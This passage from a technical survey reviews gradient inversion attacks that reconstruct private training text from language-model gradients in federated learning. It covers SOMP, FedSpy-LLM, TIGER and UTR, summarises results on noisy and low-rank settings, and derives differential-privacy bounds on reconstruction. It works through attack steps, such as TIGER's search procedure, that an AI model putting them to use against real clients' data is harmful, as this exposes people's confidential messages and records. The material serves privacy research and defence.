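As the number of tokens in a batch approaches the number of dimensions, the gradient spans almost the whole space and DAGER's test accepts too many wrong tokens. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) replaces the test with a ranking. An attention layer has several parallel parts called heads, each with its own slice of the gradient. A token that was in the text should fit the slices of many heads, so the attack keeps the tokens that fit best overall. It then builds candidate texts from them with a beam search that also favours fluent language.

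SOMP then decides which candidates were in the batch. The observed gradient is the average of a few texts' gradients. The attack picks the candidate whose gradient is best aligned with the observed one, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the best match to the remainder. After each choice, it recalculates the contributions of all the candidates chosen so far. It stops once it has as many texts as the batch contained, or earlier if the remainder is close to zero. This technique is known in signal processing as orthogonal matching pursuit, and removing it weakened the attack more than removing any other component.

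Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores.

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 / 94.3 | 99.5 / 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 98.3 / 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 94.4 / 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 / 39.2 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

DAGER and SOMP recover a similar share of words from small batches, but DAGER increasingly joins words from different reviews. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128.

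*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) combines the subspace method with gradient matching. The attack adjusts a dummy text as DLG does, but penalizes dummy vectors that leave the span of the first attention layer's gradient. This narrows the search without a separate test of every combination of tokens, so the attack also works on encoders. To order the recovered tokens, it tries each remaining token in the next position and keeps the one that brings the partial text's gradient closest in direction to the observed gradient.

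On BERT with batches of eight, FedSpy-LLM scored 80 on CoLA and 62 on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 64 and 32 for DAGER. On clinical notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database, FedSpy-LLM scored 51 and DAGER scored 22. DAGER was better for batches of one or two short texts, and on GPT-2 with CoLA it stayed ahead up to a batch size of 64. At a batch size of 128, FedSpy-LLM scored 33 on GPT-2 with CoLA and 20 on the clinical notes, so the attacker recovers scattered words rather than readable text.

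Comparisons between these papers are uncertain because each team ran its rivals' attacks itself. For GPT-2 and batches of 32 film-review sentences, Petrov and colleagues report a score of 98 for DAGER, but Meerza and colleagues report 75. Li and Li report 68 for DAGER on GPT-2 with batches of eight full reviews. Unless those reviews averaged 96 tokens or fewer, the batches contained more tokens than GPT-2 has dimensions (768), and Petrov and colleagues found that the attack mostly failed above that limit.

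### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many engineers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Their width r, called the rank, is far smaller than the dimensions of the weight matrix. Clients send gradients only for these thin matrices, so an attacker has much less data from which to reconstruct the text.

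The rank also limits the subspace method, because the gradient of a thin matrix cannot span more than r dimensions. With r = 256, DAGER scored between 94 and 95 on LLaMA-2. However, Sami, Sen and Güler point out in *MineGrad* (2026) that r is typically between 1 and 64 and that DAGER needs a batch of at most r tokens. At such ranks, exact recovery is limited to a few short sentences.

Partial recovery remains possible. FedSpy-LLM adds a second penalty, which discourages the dummy vectors from drifting in directions that the low-rank gradient does not constrain. Meerza and colleagues tested it with SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning, and with FedAdapter, which trains small extra modules inside the network. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for batches of four CoLA sentences:

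| Model | All parameters trained | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Training fewer parameters made the attack much less accurate, but it still recovered between two fifths and three quarters of the words. Accuracy fell most for LLaMA-2, the largest of the three models.

All the attacks described so far are passive. A server that tampers with the model before sending it out can extract more, and Sami and colleagues show that this works even when a batch has more tokens than the LoRA rank.

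### How realistic the attacks are

Some researchers think these experiments exaggerate the danger. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews gradient inversion, tests leading attacks in a range of settings, and concludes that the attacks are "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". In its tests, the attacks performed poorly with practical forms of local training, depended heavily on the model, and often failed after the client applied simple processing to the gradient. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) disputes a related objection, that the attacks work only with small batches or when the attacker already knows what kind of data the clients have, and develops stronger attacks for more realistic settings.

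Much of the research on gradient inversion concerns images, and the objections are weaker for the newest attacks on text. DAGER, for example, requires no knowledge of the clients' data, labels or text lengths, and it still works when clients take several local training steps. Its success depends on the model, but it works best on large decoders, the design used by most current language models.

The evidence on simple processing is also mixed, and a defence that stops one attack may fail against a later one. One common method is pruning, in which the client sends only the largest entries of the gradient and sets the rest to zero. Zhu and colleagues reported that pruning more than 20% of the entries stopped DLG. When Feng and colleagues pruned 75%, the best version of LAMP scored 28 on ROUGE-1, but one version of GRAB scored 80. Even with 99% pruned, GRAB scored 67, while the model's accuracy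 measure fell from 0.77 to 0.45.

The objection about batch size is much stronger. If the attacker sees only the sum of many clients' gradients, the clients are equivalent to one client with a very large batch. Feng and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. With secure aggregation, 100 clients with eight texts each would produce a batch of 800, while the largest batch in these attack experiments was 128. Meerza and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker sees each client's gradient before aggregation. Gboard sums the updates of at least 6,500 phones per round, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a passive attacker could extract individual messages from such a sum.

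Without secure aggregation, the relevant batch is the data one client used for its update. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, DAGER's limit for exact recovery is about 136 messages of 30 tokens, or almost four documents of 1,024 tokens. Many phone users would type less than that between updates, but a hospital training on long notes could exceed the limit in a single step. In that case, DAGER could not recover the notes exactly, but SOMP or FedSpy-LLM might still recover part of them.

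Researchers also disagree about whether servers that tamper with the model are a serious threat. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that they are not in practice if clients run the statistical check it proposes on the parameters before training. The check cannot detect DAGER or GRAB, because they leave the model unchanged.

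## The mathematical limit on reconstruction from noisy gradients

Noise that defeats every known attack may still fail against a better one. Differential privacy's guarantee covers all attackers, but ε limits how well they can infer whether an example was in the training data, so researchers have derived separate limits on reconstruction.

### Reconstruction robustness

Most of this work uses a definition from Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. The attacker knows the training algorithm and every training record except one, z. They also have a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they know about z before they see any output. An attack R takes the output θ and returns a guess, and an error function measures how far the guess is from z. Training is reconstruction-robust with bound γ if

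P[error(z, R(θ)) ≤ r] ≤ γ

for every attack R and every set of other records. The threshold r decides what counts as success, and the probability covers both the draw of z from the prior and the noise in training.

The bound depends on the prior success probability κ, which is the highest chance that any fixed guess, made without seeing θ, comes within r of z. If the attacker wants only the four digits on a licence plate in a photograph, κ is 1 in 10,000, however many pixels the photograph has. For text, success could mean recovering every token, scoring above 80 on ROUGE-L, or getting only the diagnosis right, and κ is larger for the easier goals. Balle and colleagues regard the choice of goal as a policy question. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) argues that no mathematical definition seems to match intuition in every case.

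The simplest bound follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose training satisfies ε with δ = 0. For a given z, consider all the outputs from which the attack would recover it. Adding z to the data makes those outputs at most e^ε times as likely as they were without it. Without z in the data, the output contains no evidence about z, so the attack is only guessing and succeeds with probability at most κ, averaged over the prior. Therefore

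γ ≤ κ · e^ε.

When δ is positive, the bound becomes κe^ε + δ, as Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023) show in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*.

For the licence plate, the bound is 0.55% at ε = 4 and 30% at ε = 8, and above ε = 9.2 it no longer limits reconstruction. For a secret with κ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is only 0.3% at ε = 8, although an observer could already be almost certain about membership at that ε.

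### A sharper bound from σ, q and T

Hayes and colleagues obtained a tighter bound by analyzing the noise directly instead of using ε. When z is absent from the training data, the outputs from which an attack recovers z have an average probability of at most κ. The bound is the highest probability that such a set of outputs can have when z is present.

For one noisy sum over the whole dataset, this is the familiar problem of telling N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1). The best set contains all measurements above a threshold that pure noise exceeds with probability κ. When z is present, the measurement exceeds that threshold with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + 1/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If all T steps use the whole dataset, the attacker can average T measurements, which gives

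γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ).

κ corresponds to the false-alarm rate of a membership test and γ to its detection rate. Favouring some records over others cannot raise an attack's average success above γ, because the detection rate grows more slowly as the false-alarm rate rises.

For κ = 10⁻⁶, Φ⁻¹(κ) is −4.75. One release with σ = 0.5 adds 1/σ = 2 to this, so the bound is Φ(−2.75), or about 0.003. The bound reaches one half at σ ≈ 0.21. At σ = 0.01 the added term is 100, so the bound is practically 1 and the noise provides no useful guarantee. The simpler bound, κe^ε + δ, is looser. For σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 10, which gives 0.022, about seven times the sharper value.

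With random batches, γ has no such formula, so Hayes and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw many sequences of pure noise, compute how much more likely each sequence would be with z present, and use the fraction κ with the highest ratios. With κ = 10⁻⁶, a million draws leave only one sequence, so the estimate is poor. Kaissis and colleagues replace the simulation with a series approximation that takes about 1.5 seconds, but the result is not necessarily an upper bound.

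An older bound by Balle and colleagues is looser but always valid. If training has Rényi divergence at most ρ at order α, then

γ ≤ (κ · e^ρ)^((α−1)/α).

The MNIST run used earlier to compare accountants had ρ = 0.47 at order 17. For κ = 10⁻⁶, an attacker who does not know which batches contained the record therefore succeeds with probability at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the attacker knows which 15 batches contained it, the closed formula applies with √15/1.3 in place of √T/σ, and the bound rises to 3.8%, about 10,000 times as high.

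### How many bits the noise lets through

Information theory gives another limit. Mutual information measures how much, on average, the output reduces the attacker's uncertainty about z. It cannot exceed the average privacy loss when z is present. For one full-batch step, the loss at a measurement t is (2t − 1)/(2σ²), and t averages at most 1 when z is present. One clipped and noisy release therefore reveals at most

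1/(2σ²) nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, prove the corresponding bound for DP-SGD with random batches and show that the limits for successive steps add up. The number of parameters does not enter the calculation.

At σ = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. For comparison, suppose the attacker's uncertainty about a sentence is 4 bits per token, as if each token were a choice among 16 equally likely ones. A 20-token sentence then has 80 bits of uncertainty, or about 10²⁴ equally likely versions. The table gives both limits for an attacker who sees repeated releases computed from that sentence, each with σ = 0.5.

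| Releases | Information, at most | Chance of exact recovery, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 bits | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 29 bits | 0.005% |
| 20 | 58 bits | 10% |
| 27 | 78 bits | 57% |
| 28 | 81 bits | 64% |
| 40 | 115 bits | 99% |

At 28 releases, the information limit no longer rules out full recovery, and the sharper bound passes one half at almost the same point. Recovery may still be difficult beyond that point, but the noise no longer guarantees that it will fail.

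The number of releases needed depends on how many bits of information each token is assumed to carry. At 2 bits, 14 releases are enough. An attacker who knew nothing about language and had to choose among all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would need 104. Better language models make text more predictable to an attacker, so the same noise provides less protection.

When σ is small, the limit also allows a single release to carry enough information to reconstruct text. At σ = 0.01, the limit is 5,000 nats, or 7,200 bits, enough for 1,800 tokens at 4 bits each. For the 20-token sentence, the limit no longer rules out exact recovery from one release once σ falls to about 0.1.

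For the whole VaultGemma run, the average privacy loss of one sequence is about 0.0016 bits if the observer does not know which batches contained it, but the limit is 7.7 bits if the observer knows the four batches that did. Even 7.7 bits is very little for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, provided its content does not recur in other sequences.

### Approximate recovery

An attacker may be satisfied with a rough copy. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, bound the average squared error of any reconstruction of a record with d coordinates. Relative to the record's average squared length, the error is at least

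(1/(2πe)) · exp((2/d)(h − ρ)),

where h is the entropy of the record after scaling and ρ is its concentrated differential privacy value, which is T/(2σ²) for full-batch training. If the coordinates are independent normal variables, this simplifies to e^(−2ρ/d). At ρ = d/10, every attack leaves at least 82% of the error. At ρ = d, the minimum is only 14%.

They also show that an attack can succeed once ρ is well above d, though only for linear regression with noise added to the trained model. If the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the threshold falls from d to s. In their tests on photographs of elephants and pandas, with up to 12,288 numbers per image, attack success depended on the ratio ρ/d.

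The result for low-dimensional data matters for text because the attacker only has to choose among possible sentences, even though a program may represent a 20-token sentence by 15,360 numbers, 768 for each token. If each token carries 4 bits of uncertainty, the sentence carries about 55 nats, so the relevant threshold for ρ is near 55 rather than 15,360.

Bourne and Allison calculate the minimum error in reconstructing real images and compare it with the error from always guessing the average image. At ε = 8, the minimum root-mean-square error was 68% to 75% of this baseline across four datasets. For photographs of celebrities' faces, it was still 51% at ε = 16, where the classifier was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point less than with ordinary training. These are averages over the whole population, so an attack may recover some images much more accurately.

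*From Mean to Extreme* (2024) studies an attacker with no prior knowledge. It derives the expected error of a specific attack that would recover the data perfectly without noise. This setting is closer to many real attacks, but it does not cover an attacker with a good language model.

### Attacks on noisy image gradients

To test how closely real attacks approach the limit, Hayes and colleagues used the image attacks mentioned earlier, in which the attacker knows every image but one. They trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits, and the last layer of a large pretrained network on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Training ran for 100 steps, each using all the data.

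To attack the final model, they trained 40,000 similar models, each with a different image in place of the missing one, and then trained another network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. To attack the gradients, they subtracted the known images' gradients from each noisy sum and applied gradient matching to the remainders from all 100 steps.

The final-model attack failed, and the gradient attack worked well on MNIST only once ε was in the hundreds. On the more complex CIFAR-10 images, it began to work well only between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000. The gradient attack used almost no prior knowledge beyond the image size, the range of pixel values and the correct label.

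In a different attack, the attacker had ten candidate images, one of which was the missing one. For each candidate, the attacker computed the clipped gradient at every step, took its dot product with what was left of the noisy sum, and added up the results, then chose the candidate with the highest total. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was very close to the upper bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100, so the bound is nearly tight in this setting and a better attack could gain little. At ε = 10, the closed formula gives about 76%, while the older Rényi bound is practically useless with so few candidates.

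The bound and the attack were still fairly close with about 1,000 candidates when ε was below 10. The gap widened with more candidates or a larger ε. The attack also did worse than the bound when many gradients were shorter than C and therefore not clipped, because the noise was larger relative to the signal.

The attacker used knowledge of the other records to subtract their gradients. Without this subtraction, success fell slightly with four other images in the data, and the attack failed completely with 128. A server that receives the gradient of a single text has no other gradients to subtract, so it doesn't need this knowledge.

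### Why ε alone does not determine the risk

In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 steps, and changed only the sampling rate q and the noise needed to keep ε constant. With ten candidate images, they found:

| Sampling rate q | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.20 | about 0.15 |
| 0.99 | about 0.35 | about 0.32 |

Kaissis and colleagues explain that a single (ε, δ) pair determines only part of a run's curve of false-alarm and detection rates, while the limit on reconstruction depends on the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of κ, here 0.1. If we knew only that ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, we could not rule out a reconstruction success rate of 98%. A developer who wants to limit reconstruction should therefore calculate γ from σ, q and T, and publish those settings so that others can repeat the calculation for a different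 κ.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that the same curve limits an attacker's success at reconstructing a record, inferring one attribute, and singling a person out. They used it to choose the noise for fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They set the noise so that training would raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 15 percentage points for any κ. Compared with a Rényi calculation, the tighter bound allowed about 20% less noise and raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

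They also analyzed state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from ε puts the worst-case increase in an attacker's success rate at more than 99 percentage points. The Rényi calculation puts it at 73 points, and their own method puts it at 52.

### Comparison with other bounds

In 2022, Chuan Guo, Brian Karrer and others proved a lower bound on the squared error of a reconstruction. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Hayes and colleagues give the bound as 1/(4(e^ε − 1)), which is about 0.00001 at ε = 10, far below the error of any attack they tried. Bourne and Allison add that the usable versions of the bound cover only unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average. Real attackers use prior knowledge, which makes their guesses biased but more accurate. The 2022 work marked an error of 1 as "perfect privacy", although guessing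 the middle value for every pixel, without using the model, gives an error of at most 0.25.

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) instead limits the attacker's chance of picking the right record from a list. It uses Fano's inequality to convert mutual information into a limit on that chance. The table compares this bound with Hayes and colleagues' bound for a single full-batch step. The values are the attacker's advantage, (success − κ)/(1 − κ), which is 0% for blind guessing and 100% for certainty.

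| Candidates | σ | Fano, formula | Fano, simulated information | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 98% | 77% | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 59% | 40% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 86% | 55% | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 35% | 21% | 8% |

The difference between the two bounds grows with the number of candidates. For the 20-token sentence after ten releases, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of up to 37%, compared with 0.005% under the sharper bound. Fano's limit is looser because it uses only the average information released, which is 29 bits here. A program that publishes the whole sentence in a third of runs and nothing in the rest could have the same average, although Gaussian noise does not behave that way.

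In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to language and show that longer secrets need less noise. By the closed formula, keeping the chance of recovery from one release below 1% requires σ ≥ 0.72 for a random four-digit code but only σ ≥ 0.17 for a random 16-digit code.

### How large can ε be?

In 2018, Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues argued in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* that it is reasonable to protect only against reconstruction when the observers are curious insiders, such as employees of the company training the model. These insiders know little about any one person's data, so κ is small. Balle and colleagues extended the argument to the kind of guarantee DP-SGD provides, proving that if the attacker knows little about a record with d coordinates,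 the chance of recovering it remains negligible as long as ε grows more slowly than d.

Limiting reconstruction can take much less noise than achieving a small ε. For κ = 10⁻⁶ and one release, σ = 0.41 keeps the chance of recovery at 1% and corresponds to an ε of about 12.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Reducing ε to 1 would take nine times as much noise. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite similar findings in medical imaging, and a 2024 study by Aerni and others in which training with ε well above 1,000 protected better against membership attacks than several defences with no proven guarantee. They also cite Edwige Cyffers, who argued in 2025 that developers should not reject large ε in favour of methods with no guarantee.

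This argument is sound only if κ is small. In the table, an attacker sees one full-batch release and tries to recover different things from it.

| What the attacker does not know | κ | Bound at σ = 1 | Bound at σ = 0.5 | Bound at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a test was positive, at even odds | 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Which of 20 equally likely diagnoses | 0.05 | 26% | 64% | 100% |
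| A random four-digit code | 10⁻⁴ | 0.3% | 4% | 100% |
| A secret with a million equally likely values | 10⁻⁶ | 0.009% | 0.3% | 100% |
| A 20-token sentence with 80 bits | 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 41% |

The same message can belong in several rows, depending on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows that a note reads "the patient has", followed by one of 20 diagnoses, the length of the note gives no protection. At σ = 0.5, the bound practically rules out recovering the whole unknown sentence but allows a 64% chance of learning the diagnosis, which may be the only part that matters.

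A developer can therefore make a system look safer by choosing a goal that is too hard for the attacker. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically low κ could lead to "privacy theater", and ask developers to justify their choice. When no single value can be justified, they recommend reporting the largest increase in the attacker's success over all values of κ.

Balle and colleagues prove that protection against reconstruction is equivalent to protection against membership inference when the attacker has only two candidates. If, for every pair of equally likely records, no attacker can choose correctly more than 51% of the time, the training program satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02. Protection against reconstruction for every possible prior must cover these two-candidate cases, so it is as demanding as protection against membership inference.

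*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who, instead of having a list of possible records, knows that the record lies within a certain distance of a known point. Swapping a record for a nearby one changes the output less, so less noise is needed for the same guarantee. But the guarantee applies only within the chosen distance, and a small change of wording can change a record's meaning, for example from saying that a patient is healthy to saying that they are sick.

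Uneven priors also weaken the bound, because κ depends on the most likely record, as Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*. If one message in a hundred reads "OK, thanks", then κ is at least 1% for exact recovery, and the bound at σ = 0.5 is at least 37%. An attack that recovered a rare, confidential message would not contradict that bound, even though nobody could have guessed the message beforehand. Swanberg and colleagues address this by calculating the prior chance of success for a particular attack instead of using the chance of guessing the most likely record.

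Repeated text raises the information limit fastest. If six records containing the same 20-token sentence all enter one step, their gradients can shift the sum by 6C instead of C. The limit grows with the square of the shift, so at σ = 0.5 it rises from 2.9 bits to 104, more than the 80 bits in the sentence. Six copies in one release can therefore remove protection that would last for 27 releases with a single copy.

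## Experiments that attack noisy gradients of language models

The information limit implies that one noisy gradient reveals at most 2.9 bits about its text at σ = 0.5, but up to 7,200 bits at σ = 0.01. Attacks on text should therefore succeed under weak noise and fail under strong noise, but the published results fit this pattern less neatly. One attack recovered most of a text under noise of 0.001, another did so under noise of 0.5, and a third failed almost completely at 1.5. All three papers use σ for the noise, but the symbol does not stand for the same quantity in all of them.

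### Converting the noise to one scale

In DP-SGD, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the sum of the clipped gradients, divided by the clipping norm C. Many researchers who try to reconstruct text from gradients skip the clipping and add Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation s to every coordinate of the gradient. If a client clips the gradient of a single text to norm C and adds this noise, then σ = s/C. If it averages the clipped gradients of L texts before adding the noise, then σ = sL/C.

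Without clipping, gradient length has no bound C, so noise of any standard deviation s gives no differential privacy. We can still calculate how well the noise hides one particular text. An attacker who suspects that the text was used can measure the noisy gradient along the direction of the text's gradient. If the text's gradient has length g, the signal is g and μ = g/s. For a gradient of length 1, noise with s = 0.001 gives μ = 1,000, whereas DP-SGD with σ = 0.5 gives μ = 2.

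At μ = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 504,000, and the information limit is about 720,000 bits. To match DP-SGD at σ = 0.5, the raw noise on a gradient of length 1 would have to rise 500-fold, to 0.5. A longer gradient would need proportionally more noise.

### An attack that tolerates weak noise

The attack in *DAGER* recovers whole batches exactly but is very sensitive to noise. It accepts a token only if its embedding lies within a small fixed distance of the span of a layer's gradient. Noise pushes the embeddings of correct tokens beyond that distance, so the attack rejects them and recovers nothing.

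Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced this yes-or-no check with a gradual search. Their attack assumes that the attacker knows the number of texts and the length of each, but not the labels or the gradient of the embedding table. On a decoder model, it works as follows:

1. For each of the first 15 layers, find the strongest directions in the gradient, as many as the batch has tokens.
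2. Put a random vector in the first position of the text. Draw it from a distribution fitted to the embeddings that occur at that position in public text.
3. Run the vector through the layers. At each one, scale the result to length 1 and measure its distance from the space of the strongest directions.
4. Adjust the vector to reduce the sum of the squared distances, for up to 3,000 steps.
5. Repeat from 500 random starts and keep the best vector.
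6. Go on to the next position, using the vectors found so far as the beginning of the text.
7. At the end, replace each vector with the nearest token embedding.

A correct token now only has to fit the noisy gradients of 15 layers better than other vectors do, rather than pass a threshold in any one layer.

When a batch contains several texts, the search could find the same opening token repeatedly, so the attack penalizes openings that resemble earlier ones. In a test with four texts, removing this penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 55 to 32.

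Kalikman and colleagues attacked Gemma-3-4B, a decoder model with four billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens. They added noise to the unclipped gradient and averaged the ROUGE-1 scores over ten batches:

| Attack | Texts | No noise | s = 0.00001 | s = 0.00005 | s = 0.0001 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | 1 | 93.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TIGER | 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
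| TIGER | 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| TIGER | 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| TIGER | 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER's scores of zero come from a fault in the attack and do not show that the noise protects the text. Storing the gradient in a 16-bit format, with no noise, also reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER still scored 94.5 on batches of four.

TIGER can find the gradient's strongest directions because the noise is spread over the whole matrix. In a matrix with m rows and n columns of independent noise with standard deviation s, no direction has a strength, or singular value, much above s(√m + √n). For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix and s = 0.001, that limit is about 0.09, while the noise as a whole has length 2. A gradient of length 1 is therefore shorter than the noise, but any of its directions with a strength well above 0.09 still stands out, while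 the noise hides weaker ones. A larger batch divides the gradient among more tokens, so more tokens have weak directions.

Recovery falls with larger batches only partly because the signals are weaker. At s = 0.00005, the attack scored 91.2 on one text of 128 tokens but only 39.7 on eight texts of 16 tokens, which have the same total length. Most of the difficulty seems to come from separating the texts. Even if averaging reduced each text's gradient from length 1 to 1/8, s = 0.001 would give μ = 125 for each text, and the limit would still be about 11,000 bits. The score of 19.4 for eight texts therefore applies only to this attack, and a better one might recover much more.

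The attack was weaker on EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with about 300 million parameters. Each position in an encoder depends on the whole text, so TIGER has to adjust all the vectors together. Noise of s = 0.00001 reduced TIGER's ROUGE-1 score for one text from 90.8 to 48.1. For a batch of 16 texts, the score fell from 60.3 to 22.3, about the same as LAMP's 22.9. At this noise level, μ is 100,000 for a gradient of length 1, so developers can't rely on the noise for protection.

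To find out how much noise the model could tolerate, Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on invented facts and gave it multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely changed until s exceeded 0.01, and it approached random guessing at s = 1. They tested the attack only up to s = 0.001, so its success between 0.001 and 0.01 is unknown.

They describe their results as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy. But they did not clip the gradients or report an ε, so the experiment did not test a differential privacy guarantee. It does show that noise too weak to affect accuracy can leave a short text almost fully readable.

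The same noise per coordinate could protect a text more in a larger batch. If a client clipped each text's gradient to C = 1, averaged 50 of these gradients and added noise of s = 0.01, σ would be 0.01 × 50/1 = 0.5. With eight texts, σ would be only 0.08. Clipping would also affect training, so the accuracy that Kalikman and colleagues measured without clipping may not carry over.

### Strong noise against an adapter attack

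Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, clipped the gradients to C = 1 and tested much stronger noise. In their setting, clients freeze the language model and train only adapters, small modules placed between its layers. Each adapter passes its input through a narrow layer and then expands it again.

For each unit in the narrow layer, the UTR attack divides the gradient of the unit's weights by the gradient of its bias, which gives a mixture of the inputs that activated the unit. It tests every token in the vocabulary against the span of these mixtures to get an unordered list of words. It then builds sentences word by word, discards ungrammatical or incoherent ones, and checks the rest against the gradient of a later adapter.

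Without noise, UTR recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B. The attack can identify no more tokens than the narrow layer has units. On GPT-2 Large, it recovered a batch of 32 film reviews but scored zero on a batch of 64.

With noise, Chen and colleagues report these approximate ROUGE-1 scores:

| σ | BERT | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
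| 1.5 | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 2.0 | below 2 | below 2 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The text of the paper gives different values, with a score below 2 at σ = 1.0 and zero at σ = 1.5. Both sets of values fit the mathematical limits. The information limit is 7,200 bits at σ = 0.01 and 0.3 bits at σ = 1.5. The scores of 13 and 15 may come from common words that an attacker could guess without seeing the gradient. The table has no results between σ = 0.01 and σ = 1.5, where the noise begins to protect whole sentences.

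Pruning was a less reliable defense. The attack still scored between 60 and 65 when the client set the smallest 90% of the gradient's entries to zero, and about 25 when the client set the smallest 99% to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that noise strong enough to stop the attack makes the model unusable. But they report BERT's accuracy only at σ = 0.0001 (81.2%) and σ = 10 (69.2%), and the attack had already failed at σ = 2. The accuracy loss also depends on σC/L, so averaging over more texts or clients would have reduced it at the same σ. Their evidence does not rule out a setting that stops the attack and keeps the model useful.

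The defence in this experiment also doesn't protect against the attacker that Chen and colleagues assume, which is the server. The server adds the noise after combining the clients' gradients, so it can read each client's gradient before adding any noise. The results apply only to an outsider who sees the noisy total.

### Does large noise fail?

*AEGIS* (2026) presents a defence against gradient inversion and argues that ordinary DP-SGD noise is not enough. To support this, it adds raw noise of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 to all the gradients of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, then runs DAGER on them. DAGER's ROUGE-1 score, averaged over two datasets, never fell below 5 for any model. Noise of 0.1 also made GPT-2's training on film reviews unstable.

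However, s = 0.1 is too small to test DP-SGD at an ordinary privacy level. For a gradient of length 1, it gives μ = 10, which corresponds to ε ≈ 92 and a limit of 72 bits, or about 18 tokens at 4 bits each. For a gradient of length 10, the limit would be 7,200 bits. The same paper runs DP-SGD with per-example clipping at C = 1 and σ = 1, but only to measure its speed. A training step took 2.3 to 7.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

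The results also varied greatly between datasets. On LLaMA-2-7B with s = 0.001, DAGER scored 51 on Wikipedia text and 5 on film reviews. Gradient length may explain part of this gap, because noise of a fixed scale hides a long gradient less well than a short one. Clipping would have capped the length in both datasets.

DAGER scored 51 in *AEGIS* but zero in the tests by Kalikman and colleagues, even though those tests used a hundredth of the noise. The two teams ran different versions of the attack. In *AEGIS*, DAGER used thresholds chosen for each family of models and also had the gradient of the embedding table. Kalikman and colleagues withheld that gradient and used a strict threshold of 10⁻⁵ in the first layer.

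The paper attributes DAGER's success to the embedding table, whose non-zero gradient rows reveal the tokens, and argues that this signal survives ordinary noise. For GPT-2, whose table has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers, the signal survives weak noise but not strong noise on a clipped gradient. At s = 0.1, a row that contains only noise has a length of about 2.77, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A row would need to be about 0.29 longer to stand out from all the others, which requires a real gradient of length at least 1.3. If the client had clipped the whole gradient to C = 1, no row's gradient could be that long before noise was added. At s = 0.001, a gradient of length 0.013 would be enough.

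The AEGIS defence itself depends on strong noise. It works in three parts:

- The client freezes the attention layers, so they have no gradient.
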